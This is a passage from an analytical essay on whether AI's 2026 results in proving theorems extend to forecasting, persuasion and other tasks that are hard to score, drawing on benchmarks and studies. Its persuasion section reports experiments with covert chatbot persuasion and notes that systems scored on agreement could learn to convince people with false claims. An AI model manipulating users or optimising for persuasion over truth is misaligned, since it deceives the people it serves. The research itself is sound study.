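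Selection still makes the model look better than it is. A mathematician has to choose problems carefully because each one may take years, whereas OpenAI could try 4,000 and find out afterwards which were easier than they looked. The model succeeded where people had not on 372 of them, and neither had succeeded on the other 3,628. So the release shows that the model is far ahead on some open problems, but not that it would be ahead on one picked at random, where most likely both would fail.

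Navier–Stokes is a much clearer case of scale. Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours worked a total of 880,000 hours, or 440 years of full-time work for one person. Gasarch mentions three news outlets that put the cost at around $15 million, apparently for this problem. That is at least 15,000 times the estimated cost of a typical October result. The 7/8 result on the zeta function, which didn't come from the standard procedure, probably falls in between.

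### Breadth of reading

Roman Sauer, a mathematician whose reaction appears in Proofs and Prompts, has a favourite trick of replacing one kind of geometric space with an object from ergodic theory, a different branch of mathematics. He has used it where nobody expected it. Two papers based on the trick turned up in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that, in his words, "could not be farther apart". Sauer called the solutions deeply creative.

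In 2016 Henry Yuen proved that when two players who share quantum entanglement play many copies of a game at once, their chance of winning every copy shrinks towards zero as the number of copies grows. He did not prove that it shrinks exponentially fast. OpenAI's proof starts where his paper stopped. Yuen writes in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that it gets past the limits of his strategy with techniques that are probably known "in some collective fashion" to specialists in two other fields.

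This kind of breadth is an advantage of scale in memory. Suppose a problem needs two techniques out of a hundred, and each technique has its own specialists. There are 4,950 possible pairs, and for most pairs no one knows both techniques well enough to notice that they fit together. If the problem needs three techniques, there are 161,700 combinations. Mathematicians collectively know everything required, but they have no good way of finding out which three people should talk to each other.

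Reading alone doesn't seem to explain the proofs, because older models had read much the same literature and didn't find them. Yuen had tried GPT-5.5 on his problem about a month earlier, and it made little progress. Xiaolei Wu, a group theorist, had tried ChatGPT many times on a famous question about Thompson's group F that the October release then answered. He suspected he had failed because he didn't have the newest model or enough tokens. The newer models may have had more computation, but they also seem to be better at picking the right combination out of the thousands available, which would be a quality advantage.

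### How original are the proofs?

Counterexamples make up only about a fifth of the AI results, both in the October release and in djbinder's count of famous problems, which is slightly less than the human share. If machines worked mainly by trial and error, we would expect them to do best at finding counterexamples, because a computer can often test a candidate quickly. The low share doesn't rule out trial and error, though, because Lean can test a general proof just as mechanically.

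Specialists' opinions of individual proofs are more informative, and they vary considerably between proofs. In *A Discovery by Accident?*, vzocca writes that the disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May introduced no new techniques but combined known ones in a new way. A sceptical newsletter post, *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest headlines*, attributes such results to patient exploration of areas too exhausting to interest most mathematicians. On that reading, the model was more persistent than people but no more insightful.

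The 7/8 result seems to be similar in its methods. Its paper proves a new sieve, a tool for counting primes by removing other numbers, but describes the contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Leech and colleagues quote one verdict on its originality, "nothing much". They also quote Frank Calegari, who called it "a very strong intermediate result" that nobody had imagined anyone would prove without also proving the Riemann hypothesis. Both judgements can be right, because every expert in the field had access to the two methods but none had seen that they could be made to work together or how much would follow.

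The Unique Games proof is the machine proof most likely to contain a new idea. Proofs in this area usually replace each choice in a puzzle with a long, redundant string of bits, so that a reader can tell whether the choice is legitimate by checking only a few of them. The standard string, called the long code, has one bit for every way of labelling the options with 0s and 1s, so three options need eight bits and ten need 1,024. Researchers also have a more compact version, the short code. Moshkovitz told Aaronson that the model used neither and had invented "a completely new bizarre code" with a recursive construction, which she called "alien craziness". She still suspects there may be a proof with a more natural code. She made these comments on the night of the release and may see the construction differently once she has studied it.

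Aaronson says the new method for multiplying tables of numbers also takes a completely different approach from the one behind the previous records. In an update to the same post, he praised "the clever new ideas in all 372 of these papers", which he thinks mathematicians could use in many new ways once they understood them. This praise is generous because hardly anyone had read the papers by then.

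Gasarch jokes that AI merely combines known ideas and writes them up badly, whereas most mathematicians have new ideas and write them up well. He is being ironic, since most human papers also combine known ideas. He does think current models probably can't produce really new ideas, though the code in the Unique Games proof is evidence against this if Moshkovitz's first impression was right. He also wonders what will happen once models have proved everything that known techniques can prove. In a fairer test of originality, specialists would rate human and machine proofs without being told which were which. Nobody seems to have tried this, and the machines' writing style would make it hard to hide which proofs were theirs.

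### What people contributed

Human help complicates any claim about what machines can do alone. For the Riemann hypothesis, the help came from someone exceptionally well prepared. In his announcement, quoted in *Re* (Borretti, 2026), Alpöge says he had planned since his student days to work on the problem decades later, and had tried to learn every tool that might be relevant. He had Claude start from two ideas, one of which was new, though by his account Claude did most of the later work.

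Alpöge works for Anthropic, which profits when Claude looks capable. But he also gave away much of the credit for a very famous proof, which few people would do lightly. His account suggests that he and Claude did better together than either would have alone. This resembles chess in the years after Deep Blue, when a grandmaster could still improve an engine's play. To separate their contributions, one would have to test how far Claude gets without his starting point, and how far another expert gets with it but without Claude.

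The Navier–Stokes dispute is about whether people unintentionally helped OpenAI's model. According to *anaguma's Shortform* (anaguma, 2024), an ongoing forum thread, the disputed Codex sessions contained all of Buckmaster and Alpöge's drafts from a year of work on the problem. If the model was exposed to those drafts, it could have built on a year of work by two specialists.

OpenAI has disclosed human help at least once, for the answers it submitted in February to First Proof, a set of research problems for testing AI. According to OpenAI's *First Proof submissions*, its staff sometimes suggested that the model retry a strategy that had looked fruitful, and for some problems they chose the best of a few attempts. Such help is modest, but a proof assistant can't choose the best attempt when the attempts are in ordinary language. The single prompts used in October leave less room for guidance,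 although a prompt can itself contain a good idea, and OpenAI has published only ten of the prompts.

The Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the Millennium Prizes, has its own version of this problem. Its president, Martin Bridson, said that the institute had drawn up the rules before AI and hadn't decided whether Alpöge's proof qualifies, according to Forshaw (2026), in *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*

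People had also already posed, in precise form, nearly all of the questions that the 2026 results answer. The results are therefore evidence about solving problems, but much weaker evidence about finding them. The mathematician David Bessis (2026) argues in *The fall of the theorem economy* that the hard part of his own best work was sensing that a certain kind of theorem must exist and finding definitions in which he could state it. Once he had those, he says, the proof was easy.

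### Is a proof without understanding a proof?

Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede think the machine results fall short even as proofs. For most of history, they write in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, nobody could prove a new theorem without grasping the ideas that make it true. A proof was something mathematicians could follow and pass on to one another. It also gave each reader a reason to believe the theorem without relying on anyone's word, because the reader could in principle check every step. A person can't check 17 million lines of code, and has to trust the computers that did.

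The older formal definition of proof doesn't require any of this. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, traces it to David Hilbert, for whom a proof was a list of formal statements, each an axiom or a consequence of earlier ones. Alpöge's code meets that standard whether or not anybody understands it. The Riemann hypothesis is true whatever one calls the argument for it, so mathematicians who had assumed it in their papers can now rely on it.

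De Toffoli and Duede do have a point about the purpose of mathematics. Bessis quotes the geometer Bill Thurston, who said that its product is "clarity and understanding", not theorems by themselves. Three days after the Lean communities certified the Riemann proof, the press quoted the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". But this objection gives the ceiling thesis little support. Before November, people had neither an explanation nor a proof, so the machine settled a question that people couldn't, without reducing anyone's understanding.

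Terence Tao's distinction between generating proofs and digesting them, which includes explaining and refereeing them, is more useful here. He drew it in a lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians last summer, which McBurnett quotes. He thinks the most valuable stage is when a theorem gets "its right proof rather than its first proof". Machines have plainly overtaken the best people at generating some kinds of proof, but it is much less clear whether they have overtaken them at digesting proofs. Tao calls AI's record at explaining mathematics "decidedly mixed", because it tends to dwell on trivial points and rush through the interesting ones.

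People began trying to understand the Riemann proof almost at once, mostly with the help of AI. Besides his 265-page guide, Michael Rubinstein produced a 45-page outline of the shortened proof. Jimmie Adriazola directed Claude to write a 73-page account that lists the steps accepted without proof. Within ten days the company Axiom had extended the method to related functions, although its result still depends on three published theorems. If experts can follow the argument after a few months with such guides, that will fit Deutsch's claim that people can understand whatever machines find.

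### Deep, or just badly written?

At least some of the difficulty in reading the Unique Games paper came from poor writing rather than difficult ideas. Moshkovitz found it "so horribly written" that she couldn't read it without AI help. Its citations were often irrelevant. When she asked Astra for the exact properties of one component, it had to assemble them from claims scattered through the paper. According to Gasarch, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow asked Claude for a better version and got one. Gasarch wonders why OpenAI hadn't done the same. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* promises better citations and explanations in future releases.

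Alpöge first said that a written version of the Riemann proof came to more than 250,000 pages, but three days later he admitted that he had inflated the figure for fun. The real length is about 60,000 pages, according to *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026). "I bet most is unnecessary in the end," Alpöge added. Within days, his colleagues cut the code to less than half a percent of its length. The theorem didn't need most of the original code, so that extra length can't have been a sign of deep reasoning.

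Poor writing can also hide what the machine did. Gasarch cites three researchers who argue that a Lean proof didn't correspond to the written proof it came with, and Litt mentions similar cases. A reader of the written version may then be learning a different argument from the one Lean checked.

Better writing won't make every proof easy to understand. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that the May disproof turned out to be quite accessible, and that within a week people had adapted its main technique to disprove another major conjecture. That is consistent with the proof being made entirely of known parts. The code in the Unique Games proof is harder to explain, because a specialist can read a clear description of a strange construction and still not see how anyone would have thought of it. Moshkovitz expects to learn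 from it anyway, writing that "of course there's a lot for us to learn from the aliens."

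## Do the results carry over to questions that no rule can check?

Machines' lead in chess and mathematics has so far carried over only partly. As of late 2026, AI systems forecast world events about as well as the best people, but not clearly better. They change people's opinions more than champion debaters do, but mainly because they write much faster. Both tasks are easier to score than most of what people do at work or in politics, where there is much less evidence about whether machines do better than people.

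### Why games may mislead

A chess program has several advantages that are rare elsewhere. The rules never change, both players see the whole board, the program can play millions of practice games, and every game has a clear result. Someone planning a battle has none of these advantages. She doesn't know where all the enemy's forces are and can't fight the battle a million times beforehand, and historians may never agree on whether her plan was good.

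The journalist Timothy Lee made this case in late 2023 in Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*. More computing power makes a chess program stronger because it can look further ahead in a game about which it has complete information. Lee thinks knowledge matters at least as much for inventing something or running an organisation. He imagines a physics student who reaches the frontier of her field after twenty textbooks. Another 180 wouldn't give her a superhuman understanding, because they would mostly repeat what she already knows. Lee suspected that AI would level off near human performance on many tasks for the same reason. To get further, it would have to experiment, as Thomas Edison did with 1,600 materials for his light bulb filament, and experiments are slow and usually need other people's help.

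Lee's view is milder than the ceiling thesis. He grants that people have no "special sauce" and that machines may eventually surpass them at almost everything, but he doubts that one system could do so quickly and in every field.

A reader replied below the essay that chess programs need knowledge too, since no rule of chess makes a rook worth five pawns and people learned that by playing. This is correct, and better evaluation accounts for much of the engines' progress. But engines like AlphaZero got their knowledge from millions of quick practice games, which rather supports Lee's point about where knowledge comes from. The machine proofs of 2026 are a bigger problem for him. Models trained on the existing mathematics went well beyond it without running any experiments, because in mathematics a reasoner can produce new knowledge by thinking and checking. Physics is different, since a consistent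 theory may still be false.

Lee put his objection to Nick Bostrom, who answered that a smarter designer would need fewer experiments. It could pick a design that works whatever the unmeasured quantities turn out to be, much as Lego bricks click into place without anyone measuring them. The number of experiments this would save probably varies a lot between fields.

Narayanan and Kapoor, in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, also see feedback as the bottleneck. Self-driving cars improved through a loop much like AlphaZero's, in which better driving produced better data, which improved the driving further. The cars needed over two decades, compared with AlphaZero's few hours, because each round had to be safe on real roads. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the tasks easiest to score are the least typical of professional work, which is a fair warning about any argument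 from chess and Lean. For example, sorting legal requests by area of law has right answers, but two good lawyers may disagree about how to draft a filing, and automating the drafting would change the profession far more.

In 2025 they predicted that there would be few real tasks in which human limits matter as much as they do in chess. They expected that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly against teams with simple automated tools. They predicted the same for persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They think most of the remaining error in both areas comes from chance.

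### Chance, missing information and chaos

The Brier score, a common measure of forecasts, shows how chance limits everybody. It is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. Suppose an event really has a 70% chance. A forecaster who says 70% scores 0.09 if it happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, for an average of

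0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21

However well they reason, nobody can average a Brier score below 0.21 on events that happen 70% of the time. Somebody who says 60% averages 0.22, so being wrong by ten percentage points adds only 0.01.

Football seems to have a lot of this kind of error. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) tested seven language models on 104 matches. The best model had a Brier score of 0.497, and the bookmakers' closing odds had 0.498. The score adds up the squared errors for the three possible results, so giving each result a probability of one third would score 0.667. The best model and the bookmakers each had only about a quarter less error than that.

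Missing information is a different limit, because it may affect some forecasters and not others. A minister may have decided to resign tomorrow and told only her husband. Forecasters can't infer her decision from evidence that contains no sign of it, however well they reason. But a forecaster who has read more, or who notices that she has cancelled next week's meetings, faces less uncertainty than the rest. How much uncertainty is irreducible therefore depends on what the forecaster can find out.

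In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors grow exponentially. If the error doubles each day, an initial error e becomes e × 2^t after t days. The forecast stays useful until the error reaches the largest tolerable size, E, which happens after

t = log₂(E / e)

days. Say a forecaster knows the position of a storm to within a kilometre, and her forecast is useless once it is 1,000 kilometres out. She can see about ten days ahead. Halving the initial error to 500 metres buys her one more day. To see twenty days ahead she would need to know the position to within a metre, and for thirty days to within a millimetre. A machine with a perfect model of the weather would face the same arithmetic, since it can't reason its way to measurements that nobody took.

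Like the theorems about hardness, these limits apply to every reasoner but don't show how close people are to them. They also restrict prediction more than action. For example, a roof keeps a house dry even though nobody can forecast rain a month ahead. Someone who can adjust after each surprise doesn't need to predict very far ahead, and Bostrom's Lego design similarly avoids the need to predict.

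Even close to the limit, small differences in score can matter a lot. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* discusses a study by Goel, Reeves and colleagues, who found that the prediction markets of 2010 beat simple statistical models by only 3% for sports and 6% for films. These percentages refer to the square root of the average squared error. In the example above, that root is about 0.458 for the perfect forecaster and 0.469 for the one who says 60%, an improvement of only 2.3%. But if a market sold a contract for 60 cents that paid a dollar if the event happened, the perfect forecaster would earn 17% on average by buying it. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, is about 70% confident that there is still room at the top.

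### Forecasting against trained people

A year or two ago, the best human forecasters were clearly ahead of AI. In January 2026, superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) led the best language models by 0.017 Brier points on ForecastBench, a continuing test of AI forecasting. In *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds equated that lead to about a year of progress and extrapolated that the models would catch up in November 2026.

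AI systems seem to have caught up sooner. In July the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Half of the questions are about data series such as share prices and economic statistics, where it helps that a computer can look up a lot of numbers. The other half come from prediction platforms and often concern one-off events. A system from the company Cassi AI was the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on this second half. The institute says the results fit parity better than an AI lead, and that its human scores date from 2024.

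Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving machines with a fixed human baseline. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but its objections are reasonable. The superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, though research shows that teams do better. Some questions taken from prediction platforms, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, have little to do with geopolitics.

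The human sample is also very small. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) counts 39 superforecasters who made one round of forecasts, of which 57 on prediction-platform questions have resolved. In the example of the 70% event, the perfect forecaster beats the one who is always ten points off by an average of 0.01 per question, but the gap varies by about 0.09 from one question to the next. It would take roughly 340 such questions to show the difference convincingly. With 57, a real lead on either side could easily go unnoticed.

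Dominus also asked how much the forecasters added to the market price, which the question included. On the benchmark's index, where higher is better, copying that price would have scored 70.9 in August. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system 76.6. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none did demonstrably better after correcting for the number of tests. The benchmark's own baseline models, which don't have the research tools of the best systems, scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it. Always answering 50% would score 50. Most of those models' apparent forecasting skill therefore came from the traders. But the superforecasters also saw the prices, and some mentioned using them.

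A better comparison comes from the forecasting platform Metaculus, where a team of ten professional forecasters competes against a team of the ten best bots each season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bots' average score per question against the professionals, where zero is a tie.

| Season | Bots' score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
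| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The latest difference is far too small to be significant. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot. Combining more bots didn't help, and a team of all 274 scored −12.08. Good Judgment notes that the questions are all short-term.

Other evidence is more favourable to the machines but weaker. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) shows a bot in first place in Metaculus's summer cup on 20 August, with the competition still running, and bots in five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with a company whose bot came third in the spring. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), Alexander reports a founder's claim that his AI turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months. Alexander believes him,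 but many people are trying this, and those who lose money are less likely to report it. Some papers claim larger leads over superforecasters, but they rely on questions whose answers were already known. *AI forecasting in 2026* explains that Metaculus distrusts such tests because the answers can leak into the material the model reads.

There is little direct evidence on elections, the example Narayanan and Kapoor chose. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compares people with a prediction market on 16 races the day before the vote. The superforecasters scored 0.086 and the market 0.101 (lower is better), assuming the Democrat won the undecided race in Alaska. About two fifths of that lead came from Iowa, where the superforecasters gave the winner 52% and the market 43%. The comparison included no AI forecaster. The result suggests that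 the market had not reached the limit chance sets on accuracy, but 16 races are too few to prove much.

The forecasting prediction has therefore held so far, but it hasn't yet had a hard test. Machines would match people if people were at the limit, but they would also match them briefly on the way to overtaking them. Chess engines passed the best players without slowing down. The bots on Metaculus gained almost 19 points between the second quarter of 2025 and the spring of 2026, then only one more by the summer. If they are still level with the professionals in two years, while the underlying models keep improving, Narayanan and Kapoor will have a strong case.

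### Persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a person who argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. They weren't told which they were talking to. The table shows each group's effect compared with a chat about something unrelated.

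| Persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and could win up to £1,000. In coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and looked up what it would have said in their place. None of the human persuaders reliably did better than the AI.

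Hackenburg and colleagues then limited the AI to a debater's pace and message length, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Normally it wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while a debater wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. Even with these limits, the AI wrote somewhat more in total because its conversations lasted longer. Its lead probably disappeared because it made fewer checkable claims, about 12 per conversation, down from about 37 at full speed. The number of claims predicted the effect well for both people and machines.

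This is close to the equal-steps test for chess, and here the result supports the speed explanation. At the same length and pace, the AI was about as persuasive as the best people, but no more so. That fits the ceiling thesis, but it counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that speed is irrelevant in most areas. They had listed persuasion among the tasks where people were close to the limit, yet in written conversation a faster writer could do much better than people.

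Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, however, was about persuading people against their own interest, and people give up nothing by agreeing with a policy. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised donations by 21 pence on average, and professional canvassers raised them by 7 pence. Narayanan and Kapoor had already dismissed an earlier test with a £20 bonus because people often give to charity willingly, and Hackenburg and colleagues describe the stakes in their own study as low. About four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. In the opinion experiments, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 within five to ten months.

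Most people don't set aside fifteen minutes to let a chatbot change their mind. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) therefore gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot for everyday use. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. A second group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. A third group used only the ordinary chatbot.

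The hidden campaign moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. Expressed as a yes-or-no vote, those shifts are about 1 and 21 percentage points, and the smaller one could be due to chance. Forty per cent of the people in the hidden campaign never encountered the topic, even after the researchers added news stories and suggested questions about the economy. That explains only part of the difference. Even if the whole effect came from the other 60%, it would be only about 0.06 standard deviations among them, a sixth of the open conversation's effect, so a passing remark evidently does much less than a sustained argument.

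Velez and colleagues didn't compare the chatbot with human persuaders, and changing one's mind about basic income isn't an act against self-interest either, so neither study tests the prediction. A real test would require persuading people to give up something they badly want to keep, and researchers can't ethically put very much at stake.

### Where answers can be tested

The opposing argument, like Lee's, is based on the importance of feedback, but its conclusion is more optimistic about machines. Systems like AlphaZero and AlphaProof learned from their own attempts, a method that requires an easy way to check answers but not a board or a list of axioms. A programmer can run software against tests, and an AI researcher can train a small model in a new way and measure whether it does better. If the method works in programming and AI research, machines can help improve the tools and models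 used for everything else.

Some evidence suggests that skill does spread between fields. Alexander describes an AI superforecaster as usually an ordinary model such as ChatGPT or Claude, with a program that leads it through the research. The AI persuaders in Hackenburg's experiments were also general-purpose models following written instructions. Lee had instead expected many separate AIs, each good at what its makers knew about, because knowing French literature doesn't help anyone build a rocket. de Neufville changed his mind about using language models for forecasting partly because they had begun to solve important open problems in mathematics. In 2025 he had argued that they might be the wrong tool, because they seemed poor at finding insights near the frontier of knowledge. AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* disagrees with Alexander about forecasting bots,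 but it describes the newest models as "shooting past the best humans at much of math and coding".

The tests in these fields are less complete than the rules of chess, though. Software can pass every test and still fail in a situation nobody thought to test, or do something the customer didn't want. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor saw a wide gap between self-contained coding problems, where AI excelled, and real software engineering, where its effect was hard to measure and seemed modest. Stockfish shows both the value and the limits of testing, since testing every change by playing games has made it stronger for years but left it weak in blocked positions.

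Feedback can also be too noisy or too slow. A proof assistant can tell whether a proof is valid in a single check, but it takes hundreds of resolved questions to tell that one forecaster is ten points better than another. A company can collect that many fairly quickly for forecasts about next week, but not for forecasts about the next twenty years. If a model is trained on old questions instead, it may already have learned the answers.

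For some tasks the available score doesn't measure whether an answer is right. Persuasion is easy to score by asking people whether they agree, but in Hackenburg's experiments false claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and people could hardly tell when their partner was making things up. A system trained on that score would learn to win agreement, with little pressure to be right. The same could happen with legal advice, business strategy or essays on public policy if the only check is whether a reader finds the answer convincing.

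Tasks remain hardest to score when the result comes late, happens once and has many causes. When a government changes its education policy, nobody sees what would have happened otherwise, and people disagree about what would count as success. Choosing which scientific question to work on is similar. On such tasks, it would be hardest to show that a machine reasoned better than people, and so hardest to disprove a human-level ceiling.
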